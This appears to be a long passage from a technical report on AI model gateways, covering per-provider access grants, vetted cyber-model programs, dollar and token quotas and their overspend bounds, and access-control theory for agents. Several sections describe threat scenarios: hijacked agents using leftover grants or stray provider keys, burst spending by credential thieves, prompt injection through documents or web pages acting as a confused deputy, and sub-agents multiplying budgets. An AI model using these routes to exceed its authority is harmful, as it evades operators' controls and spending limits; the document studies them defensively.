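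A second reason is that the provider determines where the data goes. The same model is often available from several providers. For example, a company can use Claude through Anthropic or Amazon, and its prompts go to different servers in each case. A rule about data therefore has to specify the provider, while a rule about price or ability usually has to cover the model wherever it is available. In DataRobot, a rule on a publisher applies to only one provider, so a company that wants to block a publisher's models everywhere has to repeat the rule for each provider.

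Providers may also keep data for different lengths of time. In July 2026, Anthropic required customers in its program for security professionals to let it retain their data. It suggested that customers with a zero-retention agreement set up a separate workspace for the program. A company that does this needs grants that keep everyone else's prompts out of that workspace.

The third reason is that some models have dangerous abilities. A model that can find security holes for the people who will fix them can also find them for attackers. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and customers have to apply for versions that block less.

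### Vetted access to cyber models

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced its program in February. In April, the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was more permissive for vetted users, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to the program. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

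According to OpenAI, the program is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes several general-purpose models less likely to refuse defensive tasks, such as analyzing malware. Daybreak Red, which includes the specialized model GPT-5.6 Cyber, is for approved organizations that do more dangerous work, such as developing exploits and trying to break into systems with the owners' permission. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, requires a further approval. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* lists GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's own risk framework and GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High".

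Anthropic first offered its Mythos model to a group of organizations that secure critical software. On October 6, it expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, Defense. At the end of November, the company made Mythos 5.2 available to verified public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for US government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

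These programs verify organizations and individuals, but an organization's approval is attached to its account. According to a copy of an Anthropic approval notice posted by Fintable (2026), the approval covers one organization ID and does not carry over to a personal workspace or a new organization. Anthropic says that an administrator must then assign the program to particular workspaces, and that it applies only to API traffic from them.

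OpenAI also leaves Daybreak off until the customer turns it on. For API use, an account owner has to enable it for a project other than the default one, and requests have to use a key from that project, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

Under the contract in OpenAI's application form, *Be om Trusted Access for Cyber*, a customer may give access only to staff with a valid need for it and is responsible for everything that happens under the approved credentials. According to the form, these measures are not expected to prevent all misuse.

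### One approved account behind a gateway

A gateway can accidentally undo this vetting, because OpenAI accepts the key it adds no matter who sent the request. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from listed network addresses. This check can't distinguish between callers behind a gateway, because all their requests come from the gateway's address, so the gateway itself has to block unapproved callers.

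Suppose two of the example company's developers work on security, and OpenAI approves the company for GPT-6 Cyber. The company creates a separate OpenAI project for them. In Aperture, it can enter that project's key as a provider called "openai-red" and grant `openai-red/gpt-6-cyber` to the two developers. A colleague with a grant for `openai/**` cannot use the model. But if the trial grant for `**` is still there, all 42 callers can, including the support agent that talks to the public. Aperture has no deny rule, so the company has to find and remove every such grant before it adds the key.

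Restricting the specialized model by name is not enough, because Daybreak also changes how general-purpose models behave. With models released before GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that omits the Daybreak setting can default to the highest tier available to the project. An ordinary request for GPT-6 Sol could therefore get fewer refusals because the gateway sent it with the wrong key. The company can avoid this by listing only the specialized models under "openai-red". If the security team also needs GPT-6 Sol there, the grants have to distinguish between the two projects as well as between models.

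OpenAI forbids customers from using Daybreak in customer-facing products or giving outsiders access through a proxy. An internal gateway that serves only approved staff appears to comply, but giving the support agent access would break the rule.

The gateway should also send the provider an identifier for the user behind each request, without revealing the person's name. If OpenAI detects suspicious activity, it can use the identifier to suspend one user, after a human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend access for the whole organization. The gateway from Vercel, a cloud company, can forward these identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*.

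In Vercel's design, the application chooses the identifier, so it can supply a false one and attribute its usage to someone else. The labels in Cloudflare's earlier spending limits have the same problem. A gateway that has already verified the caller can avoid this by creating the identifier itself and overwriting any that the caller supplies.

According to a Korean forum post, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), customers in Anthropic's Defense tier must stop using API keys by December 15, 2026. If the post is right, a gateway that stores an Anthropic API key will need another way to authenticate for that tier.

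A grant does not control an agent's tools, so the security developers' agent could still attack a supplier's website by mistake while testing the company's own. OpenAI advises customers to check each sensitive tool call against the approved scope before it runs, and to block the call if the check is unavailable. Aperture's external checks on model requests let requests through when the check is unavailable, unless an administrator changes the setting.

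## How quotas are counted and enforced

A gateway has to check a caller's quota before it knows how much of it the request will use. Many gateways subtract the usage only after the answer is complete, so a caller that sends many requests at once can far exceed its limit. The excess depends on a few numbers, most of which an administrator can control.

### Requests, tokens and dollars

A gateway can limit requests per minute, tokens per period or dollars per period. A request limit keeps one caller from crowding out everyone else, but it does little to control spending, because a request can cost anywhere from a fraction of a cent to several dollars.

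A token limit tracks spending more closely, since providers bill by the token, but prices differ between models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a million input tokens at $0.10 on GPT-6 Luna and $10 on GPT-6 Astra, so a quota of ten million input tokens allows $1 of spending on Luna and $100 on Astra.

A dollar limit covers every model and provider with one number. Tailscale's *Aperture beta* (2026) announced Aperture's dollar quotas and gave two reasons for them: agents use orders of magnitude more tokens than a person chatting, and many engineers want to use more than one provider.

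### What a request costs

Providers charge different rates for different kinds of tokens. Input tokens make up the prompt, including any documents and the conversation so far. Output tokens make up the answer, and on the current flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic they cost five times as much as input tokens. Reasoning tokens are text that a model produces while working out its answer. Anthropic charges the output rate for them, according to *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a guide by the customer-support vendor eesel. A hard question can therefore be expensive even if the visible answer is short.

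Cached tokens are the part of a prompt that the provider has kept from an earlier request. On Claude Opus 5.5, storing a prompt for five minutes costs $5 per million tokens and reading it back costs $0.20, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Here is the bill for a coding agent that sends 100,000 tokens, 90,000 of them cached, and gets 5,000 tokens back:

| Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|
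| 10,000 new input | $4.00 | $0.040 |
| 90,000 cached input | $0.20 | $0.018 |
| 5,000 output | $20.00 | $0.100 |
| Total | | $0.158 |

If the stored copy has expired, the same request costs at least $0.50.

The gateway cannot calculate a request's exact cost in advance, because the cost depends on whether the stored copy still exists and, usually more, on how long the answer is. GPT-6 Astra can produce up to 128,000 output tokens at $50 per million, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a one-cent prompt can lead to a $6.40 answer. The provider reports the token counts with the answer, and the gateway multiplies them by the prices it has on file.

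The open-source Envoy AI Gateway counts tokens instead of dollars but lets an administrator weight them. In an example from its *Quota Policy*, an output token counts as six input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of an input token. If the weights match a model's prices, a token quota for that model works much like a dollar quota.

### Buckets and windows

Aperture keeps each quota in a bucket with a capacity of C dollars and a refill rate of r dollars per day. The bucket starts full, loses the cost of each request and refills steadily up to C. If the balance is b and the caller spends nothing for t days, the new balance is b + rt or C, whichever is smaller.

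Tailscale's *Set per-user spending limits* uses a capacity (C) of $10 and a refill rate (r) of $5 a day. A developer who spends all $10 on Monday morning has $5 on Tuesday morning and $10 again on Wednesday. A developer who returns from a month's holiday also has only $10. If the gateway subtracted every cost immediately, nobody could spend more than C + rT in T days.

Other products count spending in windows. A fixed window starts and ends at set times, and the count then resets to zero. A rolling window always covers the most recent period, such as the last 24 hours. Cloudflare offers both, according to its *Spend limits*. Envoy offers only rolling windows of up to one day. Microsoft says the token quota in Azure API Management, its general-purpose gateway for web services, resets at the start of each hour, day, week, month or year in UTC.

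This table shows the most a caller could spend under a $10 daily limit if the gateway subtracted costs immediately. The bucket holds up to $10 and refills at $10 a day.

| Method | In two minutes | In 24 hours | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | $20 | $20 | $310 |
| Rolling window | $10 | $10 | $300 |
| Bucket | About $10 | $20 | $310 |

A fixed window lets someone spend two quotas in quick succession, such as $10 just before midnight and $10 just after. The problem is worse with longer windows, because a thief who gains access to an untouched monthly quota on the last evening of the month can spend two months' money within minutes.

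A bucket spreads the second $10 over a day, but administrators can easily misjudge the total spending it allows. Tailscale's *Set a team-wide budget* presents a bucket with a capacity of $500 and a refill rate of $500 a month as a monthly cap. Since the bucket starts full, the team can spend $1,000 in the first 30 days. To hold spending to $500 in any 30 days, the capacity and the monthly refill have to add up to $500, for example a capacity of $100 and a refill of $400 a month.

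### How far spending can exceed a quota

The limit of C + rT no longer holds if the gateway admits a request whenever the balance is above zero and charges for it afterwards. Let N be the largest number of requests in flight at once, meaning admitted but not yet charged, and let c be the largest cost of a single request. Spending over a time T is then at most

C + rT + N·c

This is because the balance is positive when the gateway admits its last request, so the charges up to then total less than all the money that has been in the bucket, which is at most C + rT. The only later charges are for requests in flight, including the last one, and they add at most N·c.

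A thief who has a developer's credential from 9 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday has it for 2.5 days. With a capacity of $10 and a refill rate of $5 a day, the first two terms come to $22.50. If the thief can have 200 requests in flight at $0.50 each, the last term adds $100, for a total of $122.50. To reach that total, the thief has to spend almost all of the $22.50 first and then send all 200 requests together. A thief who starts with the burst spends $100, leaves the balance at −$90 and cannot send another request for 18 days.

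The bound holds only if negative balances carry over. Textbook buckets never go below zero, but some implementations, such as the zae-limiter library, let the balance go negative and treat it as debt. Without debt, the thief could repeat the burst as soon as the bucket held one cent. At $5 a day, the bucket gains a cent in less than three minutes, so the thief could repeat the burst about 500 times a day and spend $50,000.

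Quotas counted over a time window clear overspending more slowly. Under a limit of $10 a day, a caller could spend almost $110 each day, because the previous day's burst no longer counts. That comes to about $3,300 in 30 days, compared with $410 for a bucket that refills at $10 a day and carries overspending forward.

An administrator can also forgive debt by hand. According to Tailscale's *Check and refill budgets*, Aperture's administrators can add money to a bucket, up to its capacity, or set a new balance. Raising a balance from −$90 to $10 adds $100 to what the caller can spend.

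The easiest way to shrink N·c is to limit N. If each request takes at most two minutes, a rolling limit of 10 requests per minute keeps no more than 20 in flight, which reduces the excess in the example from $100 to $10. This is a good reason to set a request limit alongside a dollar limit. Capping the length of answers also helps, because it reduces c.

### Reserving the cost in advance

A gateway can remove the last term by reserving the most a request could use before admitting it. It refuses the request if the balance is too low, and returns the unused part when the answer is complete. The balance never goes below zero, so usage stays within C + rT.

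According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, Amazon's service for running models first deducts the input tokens plus `max_tokens`, the caller's cap on the length of the answer, from the token quota, then adjusts the deduction while the model runs. Databricks also uses `max_tokens` to reserve output capacity in advance, according to Microsoft.

This protection causes honest users' requests to be refused. AWS re:Post, Amazon's support site, gives the example of a request with 1,000 input tokens and no `max_tokens` setting. Bedrock reserves 65,000 tokens for it, which covers the input and the model's maximum output of 64,000, but the answer uses only 100. An account with a quota of 650,000 tokens per minute could start only ten of these requests at once, although together they would process about 11,000 tokens.

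The same would happen with dollars. A gateway would have to reserve $6.41 for a 1,000-token prompt to GPT-6 Astra, so a developer with a $10 bucket could run only one request at a time and could not use the last $6.40. Capping answers at 4,000 tokens would reduce the reservation to $0.21 and allow 47 requests at once, but would cut off longer answers. The gateway would also have to limit use of the provider's own tools, because OpenAI and Anthropic charge $10 per 1,000 web searches and also bill for the text the searches return.

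Another approach is to count output as the model writes it. On one of Bedrock's endpoints, the model stops in the middle of an answer if the output quota runs out, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. The caller presumably still pays for the incomplete answer.

### Which check Aperture makes

Tailscale's configuration reference for Aperture describes the quota check in two incompatible ways. It says that Aperture rejects a request if the estimated cost would bring a bucket below zero. It also says that a request may proceed if every bucket has a positive balance, and that Aperture deducts the cost after the response. A caller with $0.10 left could start a request estimated to cost $2 under the second rule but not under the first.

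The positive-balance rule fits the rest of the documentation better. According to Tailscale's *Configure overdraft quotas*, the last bucket in a chain can go negative to cover a request, and the chain then stays blocked until refills bring the combined balance above zero. That could not happen if Aperture refused every request that would overdraw a bucket. A single bucket presumably behaves like a chain of one, so the bound with N·c applies to Aperture, and debt carries over. An administrator can check this by setting a test user's balance to one cent and sending a request that costs ten cents.

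### Whose spending a quota counts

In Aperture, a quota's name determines who shares it. A quota called `daily:<user>` creates a bucket for each login name, `device:<node>` creates one for each device, and a name without a placeholder, such as `eng-team-pool`, creates a single bucket for everybody.

Machines with the same tags count as one user, so they share a `<user>` bucket. A `<node>` quota gives each machine its own bucket. The example company could then run its two agents on different machines under one tag, and a hijacked support agent couldn't spend the code-review agent's budget. For people, `<node>` is riskier, because a developer with a laptop and a desktop gets two budgets and can get a third by enrolling another device.

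Cloudflare lets an administrator "split" a rule by user, model, provider or custom label, so that each value gets its own budget. One rule can then cover all 40 developers, which helps because a gateway can have at most 20 rules. The examples in Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) include $200 a day per user and $10,000 a day for the whole gateway. If the application supplies the label, however, it can get a new budget for each request by sending a new value.

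A platform can avoid that by supplying the identity itself. *Control AI spend with per-application token rate limiting*, by Connors, Howard and Hu, describes a gateway that reads each application's workload identity from its encrypted connection. In a demonstration with a limit of 100 tokens per minute, the gateway allowed several requests for haiku before refusing one. The limit applies to a namespace, a named section of a computing cluster, so programs in the same namespace still share a quota.

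### Several limits on one request

If several Aperture quotas apply to a request, each quota's bucket must have a positive balance, and Aperture deducts the request's cost from each. With a personal bucket of $10 that refills at $5 a day, one developer can spend $160 in 30 days, so 40 developers could spend $6,400. Adding Tailscale's team bucket reduces that total to $1,000, plus any overspend from requests in flight.

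An Aperture quota has no effect until a grant refers to it, and a quota attached to a grant for one model does not cover other models. This makes the leftover trial grant from the previous section more dangerous. Suppose the support agent's quota is attached to its grant for the small model. A request for the large model matches only the trial grant, which has no quota, so the agent can use the most expensive model without limit. The company can prevent this by attaching the quota to a grant that names no models, which Tailscale calls "floating". The quota then applies to every request.

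An administrator can raise a limit with overdrafts, which let a bucket borrow from others in a set order. If a developer has $0.50 left and makes a $2 request, Aperture takes $0.50 from the developer's bucket and $1.50 from the next one. In Tailscale's example, engineers with $10 personal buckets can borrow from a shared $200 pool that refills at $200 a week.

A thief with one engineer's credential can then spend $210 immediately instead of $10, and also stop the other engineers from working. Suppose the thief spends all but a few cents of the $210 and then sends 200 requests at $0.50 each, which takes the pool to −$100. A colleague who hasn't spent any of their own $10 then has a combined balance of −$90. If Aperture works as documented, it refuses that colleague's requests for about three days, until the pool has refilled enough. A company that cares more about containing a stolen credential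 than about convenience should not let personal buckets borrow from a shared one.

Envoy combines limits in the opposite way, counting a request against every matching bucket but admitting it if at least one still has room. With a default bucket of 10,000 tokens an hour and a bucket of 5,000 for each customer, a customer that has used its 5,000 can continue until the default bucket is also empty, so it can use 10,000 tokens or slightly more. The other customers still have their own 5,000. The customer bucket therefore guarantees a minimum share, which helps against denial of service, but it does not cap what one customer can use. Envoy AI Gateway plans a mode that counts requests against only one kind of bucket.

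### When a caller reaches its limit

Most gateways refuse requests over the quota with error code 429 ("too many requests"). Azure uses 429 for its limit on tokens per minute and 403 ("forbidden") for quotas that cover longer periods. A program can use the difference to decide whether to wait a few seconds or give up.

Cloudflare can also switch to a cheaper model. An administrator sets up a route with a main model and a fallback, and puts a spending limit on the main one. The support agent could then keep answering customers with the small model after using up its budget for the large one. A hijacked or looping agent would also keep running, at a lower price per token, so the fallback needs its own limit.

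Envoy's shadow mode evaluates a quota rule on real traffic and records the result without blocking anything. An administrator can run a new limit this way for a week to see whom it would have stopped, then turn shadow mode off to enforce it. Envoy silently ignores a quota if the model name in the quota does not match the name in the route. It also has a setting for a single budget across all of a provider's models, but the setting does nothing yet.

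Aperture handles mistakes in the opposite way, rejecting every request covered by a quota it cannot parse, according to Tailscale's *Troubleshooting Aperture*. This causes an outage but no unexpected bill. Answers that a content filter blocks still count toward the quota, because the provider has already produced them. Many agents retry after an error, so an agent that keeps triggering the filter can use up its quota without getting an answer.

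### Wrong prices

A dollar quota is accurate only if the gateway's price list is accurate. If the gateway records half the true cost, callers can spend twice the limit. For example, OpenAI charges double for fast mode on GPT-6 Astra. If the gateway ignored this, the $22.50 in the stolen-credential example would be $45 on the provider's bill.

Prices change often. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, it cut the price per million tokens from $10 to $8 for input and from $50 to $40 for output, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. If a gateway still applied the old prices, a developer with a $10 quota would get only $8 of use.

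Aperture infers prices from the provider's address and the request formats it supports. According to Tailscale's *Provider configuration*, generic and self-hosted providers usually fall back to OpenAI's price list, which may be unrelated to their real costs. An administrator can choose a different list, or map an unknown model to a known one with a markup. Cloudflare calls its figures best-effort estimates, and its spending limits apply only to models with known prices.

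Correcting one price in a gateway can make another wrong. OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for prompts above 272,000 tokens on GPT-6 Astra. According to LiteLLM, its gateway omits this surcharge if an administrator sets a custom input price without the matching long-prompt price. A request with 300,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs $6.75, but a gateway using only the basic rates would record $3.50.

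LiteLLM skips budget checks for a model whose price is set to zero. This is meant for free models and those a company runs itself, but entering zero for a paid model by mistake would remove its dollar limit.

Counting errors can also block people who have money left. One year, on July 1, OpenAI deducted some charges twice from prepaid and pay-as-you-go accounts over about 12 hours. Affected accounts showed negative balances, and OpenAI refused their requests until it corrected the error.

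### Counters on several servers

A large gateway runs on several servers, which need to share one count. Envoy keeps its counters in Redis, a fast database that the servers can share. Azure API Management keeps a separate count for each gateway and region and does not add them up. A caller with a quota of 100,000 tokens a month who can reach gateways in three regions can therefore use 300,000. An administrator can divide the quota by three, but then a caller who uses only one region gets a third of the intended amount.

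Even a shared count can lag. Cloudflare describes its spend limits as "eventually consistent" and warns that a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed them. N in the bound then has to include finished requests whose cost has not yet reached the server making the decision. If a caller completes 10 requests a second at $0.50 each and the count is five seconds behind, the delay alone allows another $25 in spending.

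## What access-control theory says about the worst case

Access control can limit what an agent does even when an attacker controls every word its model writes. Dantuluri and Sundi's test of a well-governed system is that a fully hijacked agent still cannot exceed the authority somebody explicitly gave it. Such limits hold only if the gateway enforces its rules on every request.

### Checking every request

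*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that papers on AI agents still cite. One of them, least privilege, limits the damage from an accident or an attack. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given permission.

Another principle is complete mediation, which means that the system checks every access to every object. According to the paper's opening part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the system therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it has to update any stored result of an earlier check when permissions change. If a gateway instead reuses each result for ten minutes, a caller can keep using a model for up to ten minutes after an administrator removes the grant.

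A gateway achieves complete mediation only if no direct route to a provider remains. Suppose the example company gives its support agent $10 a day through the gateway, but the agent's configuration file still contains its old provider key. An attacker who takes over the agent can read the file and call the provider directly. Those calls bypass the grant and the quota, so only the provider's own limits on the account apply.

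To close such routes, the company has to replace every provider key when the gateway goes live and store the new ones only in the gateway. It also has to remove its programs' own permissions to call cloud-hosted models, the gap that Rios found in Microsoft's gateway. Blocking connections from its network to the providers also helps, but it does not stop a thief from using a copied key outside that network.

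### What a compromised caller can reach

An attacker who takes over a caller can use everything the caller is entitled to, even if the caller normally uses little of it. Under allow-only rules like Aperture's, that entitlement is the union of every grant that matches the caller, including forgotten ones such as the trial grant.

Some callers can act under more than one identity. For example, an experimental agent on a developer's laptop reaches Aperture as the developer, and it may also find another agent's credential in a file. Its reach is then the union of M(g) over every grant g that matches any identity it can use, and its spending limit is the sum of those identities' quotas. Reviewing only the agent's own grants would not reveal this additional access and spending.

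### When an agent acts for a user

If a credential names both a user and an agent, the gateway has to decide whose entitlement counts. For example, a contractor who may use only the small model might ask the code-review agent, which may use only the large model, to check a change.

| Rule | Models available for the request | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The user's entitlement | Small | A hijacked agent can use every model its user may use |
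| The agent's entitlement | Large | A user can reach every model the agent may use |
| Union of the two | Small and large | Both of the above |
| Intersection of the two | None | Neither party gains anything through the other |

The safest rule is the intersection, which allows a request only if both the user and the agent may use the model, because it works without anyone knowing which of them has gone wrong. A hijacked agent can't use a model that its user lacks, and a dishonest user can't go through the agent to reach a model that only the agent may use. The gateway can apply the same rule to spending by charging each request to both the user's quota and the agent's, and refusing it if either has run out.

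The intersection blocks some useful work, and here the contractor gets no review. If the company wants the large model to review contractors' code, it can have the agent review all changes every night under its own identity. Contractors' text would still reach the large model, but only as part of a job the company chose to run.

To get the intersection, the gateway has to evaluate the user and the agent separately. If it merges all the grants that match either name, it computes the union.

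### Narrowing a credential with macaroons

An agent that hands part of its work to a helper should also hand over less authority. Attenuation means passing on a permission in a form that can be narrower than the original but never wider. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, described a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. It relies on HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, and the code does not reveal the key. At a model gateway, it would work like this:

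1. The gateway picks a random identifier, `id`, and computes a signature with a secret root key K: s₀ = HMAC(K, id). It gives `id` and s₀ to the caller.
2. To add a restriction, called a caveat, the caller uses the old signature as the key for a new one: s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveat). It passes on the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
3. The next holder can add another caveat in the same way, using s₁ as the key.
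4. When a request arrives, the gateway starts from K and recomputes the whole chain. It accepts the request if the final signature matches and the request satisfies every caveat.

Suppose a developer's coding assistant holds a macaroon with the caveats "small or large model" and "before 6 p.m." It starts a helper to summarize some documents and gives it a copy of the macaroon with two added caveats, "small model only" and "before 2:10 p.m." If one of the documents hijacks the helper, the helper can add a caveat reading "small or large model", but this can't widen its access because a request must satisfy every caveat, including "small model only". The helper can't delete that caveat either, because it would need the signature from before the caveat was added, which the assistant didn't pass on.

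A caveat can also require proof from another service. The assistant could add a caveat requiring fresh confirmation from the company's login system that the developer is still signed in, so the helper loses access soon after the developer logs out.

Macaroons are bearer credentials, so a thief can use a copy wherever the caveats permit. Only the issuing service can check a macaroon, because checking requires the root key. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, describes macaroons as a lightweight choice within a single trust domain but too limited for wider use. This limitation matters little for a gateway that issues and checks its own credentials, because the gateway is a single domain.

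With OAuth, by contrast, only the authorization server can narrow a credential, so every delegation requires a request to that server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this online exchange for centrally managed systems and offline narrowing for decentralized networks of agents. Both methods depend on correct code, and the section on flaws in gateways describes a real case in which narrowing failed.

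### The confused deputy

An attacker may not need to steal or widen a credential if a program that already has the authority will use it for them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the company lost its billing data.

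The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to have the user give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability both identifies the file and authorizes writing to it, so a user without access to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it.

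An agent that serves several users under one identity has the same weakness. Suppose the example company runs a chat agent for all 40 developers, and only the two who work on security may use GPT-6 Cyber. The agent needs a grant for that model to serve those two. When one of the other 38 asks the agent to use GPT-6 Cyber, the gateway recognizes the agent, finds the grant and forwards the request.

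The company could instruct the agent to refuse the other 38, but then a language model would be enforcing the rule, and a cleverly written message might get it to make an exception. A safer design has the agent present a credential for the user behind each request, as platforms at PayPal do, and has the gateway allow only models granted to both the agent and that user. The agent can then use GPT-6 Cyber only when it is working for one of the two security developers.

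This protects users from one another but not from what the agent reads. If a security developer asks the agent to summarize a web page that contains hidden instructions, the agent may carry them out with that developer's authority. Dantuluri and Sundi count this as a confused deputy too, because the agent uses its permission in a way nobody intended. Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of freedom from such attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence trusted actions. A model gateway receives the model's name and the prompt's text, which are seldom enough to tell whose wishes the prompt reflects.

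### Agents that create agents

The previous section showed that a bucket with capacity C and refill rate r limits spending over time T to C + rT, plus the cost of requests in flight. That limit applies to one identity. If an agent can create k sub-agents and the gateway gives each a bucket of the same size, the sub-agents together can spend k times as much.

Suppose the example company's code-review agent has a bucket of $40 that refills at $40 a day, and it divides a night's work among ten sub-agents. If each sub-agent has its own bucket of the same size, together they can spend $400 at once and $800 in 24 hours, on top of the agent's own $40 and $80. The overspend from requests in flight also grows tenfold, because each bucket can be overdrawn by its own last batch of requests.

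The number k has to include every sub-agent created during the period, even if only one runs at a time. An agent that replaces each sub-agent when its money runs out gets another $40 with every replacement, so its total spending is unlimited unless the number of new identities is capped. An agent that can enroll new devices could do this under Aperture's per-device quotas.

The simplest remedy is a shared pool, where the agent and all its sub-agents draw on the same $40 bucket. This restores the original cap but, as with agents that share a tag, one hijacked sub-agent can spend it all. This kind of arrangement conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which is to minimize what all users share and depend on.

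The agent can instead lend each sub-agent part of its own budget. The table compares the three arrangements, leaving out refills and requests in flight. In the last row, the agent lends $3.50 to each sub-agent and keeps $5.

| Arrangement | Most the whole group can spend | Most one sub-agent can spend | Effect of one hijacked sub-agent on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate $40 buckets | $440 | $40 | None |
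| Shared $40 bucket | $40 | $40 | All may have to stop |
| Loans from a $40 bucket | $40 | $3.50 | None |

When agents lend parts of their budgets to child agents, total spending stays within the original budget if each agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its children never exceeds its own budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by induction. An agent with no children stays within its budget because the system stops it at the limit. If each child and its descendants together stay within the child's budget, the parent and its descendants together stay within the parent's. The same step applies at each layer up to the first agent, however many layers there are.

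The drawback is that a sub-agent with an unusually long file to review may run out at $3.50 while the others finish with money left over. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests holding back a reserve of 10–15% and returning unused budget to a common pool as agents finish. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that create other agents, returns a retired child agent's loan to its parent and refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining balance.

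Small bookkeeping errors can break the guarantee. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a system that splits budgets between agents, accepted negative amounts. A parent agent that gave a child −$100 would have increased its own allowance by $100. The next version fixed this.

Attenuation does not replace this bookkeeping. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits a child's budget of tool calls to no more than its parent's, but the published rule compares one child at a time, so ten children that each receive the parent's full budget would all satisfy it. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two workers can hold the same narrow permission although only one of them can use the last unit of a budget. Unlike copying a permission to use the small model, which adds no models, copying a $40 budget adds $40 to the amount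 that can be spent.

The system also has to check a shared balance and deduct from it in a single step. Otherwise, several sub-agents can read the same balance before any of them deducts from it. In *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), sub-agents that shared a budget without this precaution exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. When only one sub-agent could use the counter at a time, none of 30 runs exceeded it.

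Timeouts cause a similar problem. If a sub-agent's request gets no reply, its parent may treat the request as failed and lend the money to another sub-agent. The provider may then finish the first request and bill for both. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the money reserved until it can confirm the outcome, even if that means never releasing the money. Their proof that spending stays within the budget assumes that a gateway handles every request, so it too depends on complete mediation.

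Two servers that have lost contact provably cannot both offer the same remaining dollar without risking that callers spend it twice. A company with gateways in several regions therefore has to divide each quota among them in advance or refuse some requests whenever the regions lose contact.

### Whether a permission can spread

So far the grants have stayed fixed, but in practice people change them. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* uses the example of a user named O'Hara to illustrate the difficulty. To determine whether O'Hara could ever access a certain file, one has to check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change who has access, then whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on.

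Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could answer such questions for every system. In their model, a table has a row for each user or program and a column for each object, and each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys rows and columns. The table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can ever put that right into a cell that lacked it.

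They proved that safety is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the correct answer for every system. The proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each program in the table stands for one cell of the tape, its rights record the symbol there, and creating a new program extends the tape. The commands reproduce the machine's moves, and a particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary machine will reach that state, so none can decide safety for an arbitrary protection system.

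Safety can still be decided for some particular systems and restricted kinds of rules. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation, though they considered such systems unrealistic. Safety is also decidable if no command can create anything, because the table then has a finite number of possible states, but checking them may take impractically long. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter.

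Safety remains undecidable even when commands can only add rights, never delete them, according to Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*. Aperture's lack of deny rules therefore doesn't explain why its policies can be analyzed.

Ordinary callers cannot change grants, which makes safety easier to check. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted users from the table before asking about safety, since an administrator can always give a right away. If the example company does this, nobody left in the table can run a command that changes it. Whether the support agent could ever use the large model then depends only on the grants that match the agent today. This shortcut fails if the agent is an administrator, as it is under Aperture's initial grants, or if it can add itself to a group with wider access.

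When agents can create sub-agents, the system allows creation again, but attenuation keeps the question easy to answer. Each new credential permits no more than the one it came from, so no descendant can use a model that the first agent could not. The company still has to consider credentials passed between unrelated agents. If the code-review agent can delegate to the support agent, the support agent can gain access to the large model. Suresh and Gao prevent this by tying each credential to one session and one line of descent, so an unrelated agent can't use it even if it receives a copy.

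### Harm within the rules

None of these guarantees covers harmful use of a permitted model within budget. Suresh and Gao note that expiry dates and rate limits provide no way to distinguish a legitimate call from one that an attacker directs within the same limits. The same is true of model grants and dollar quotas.

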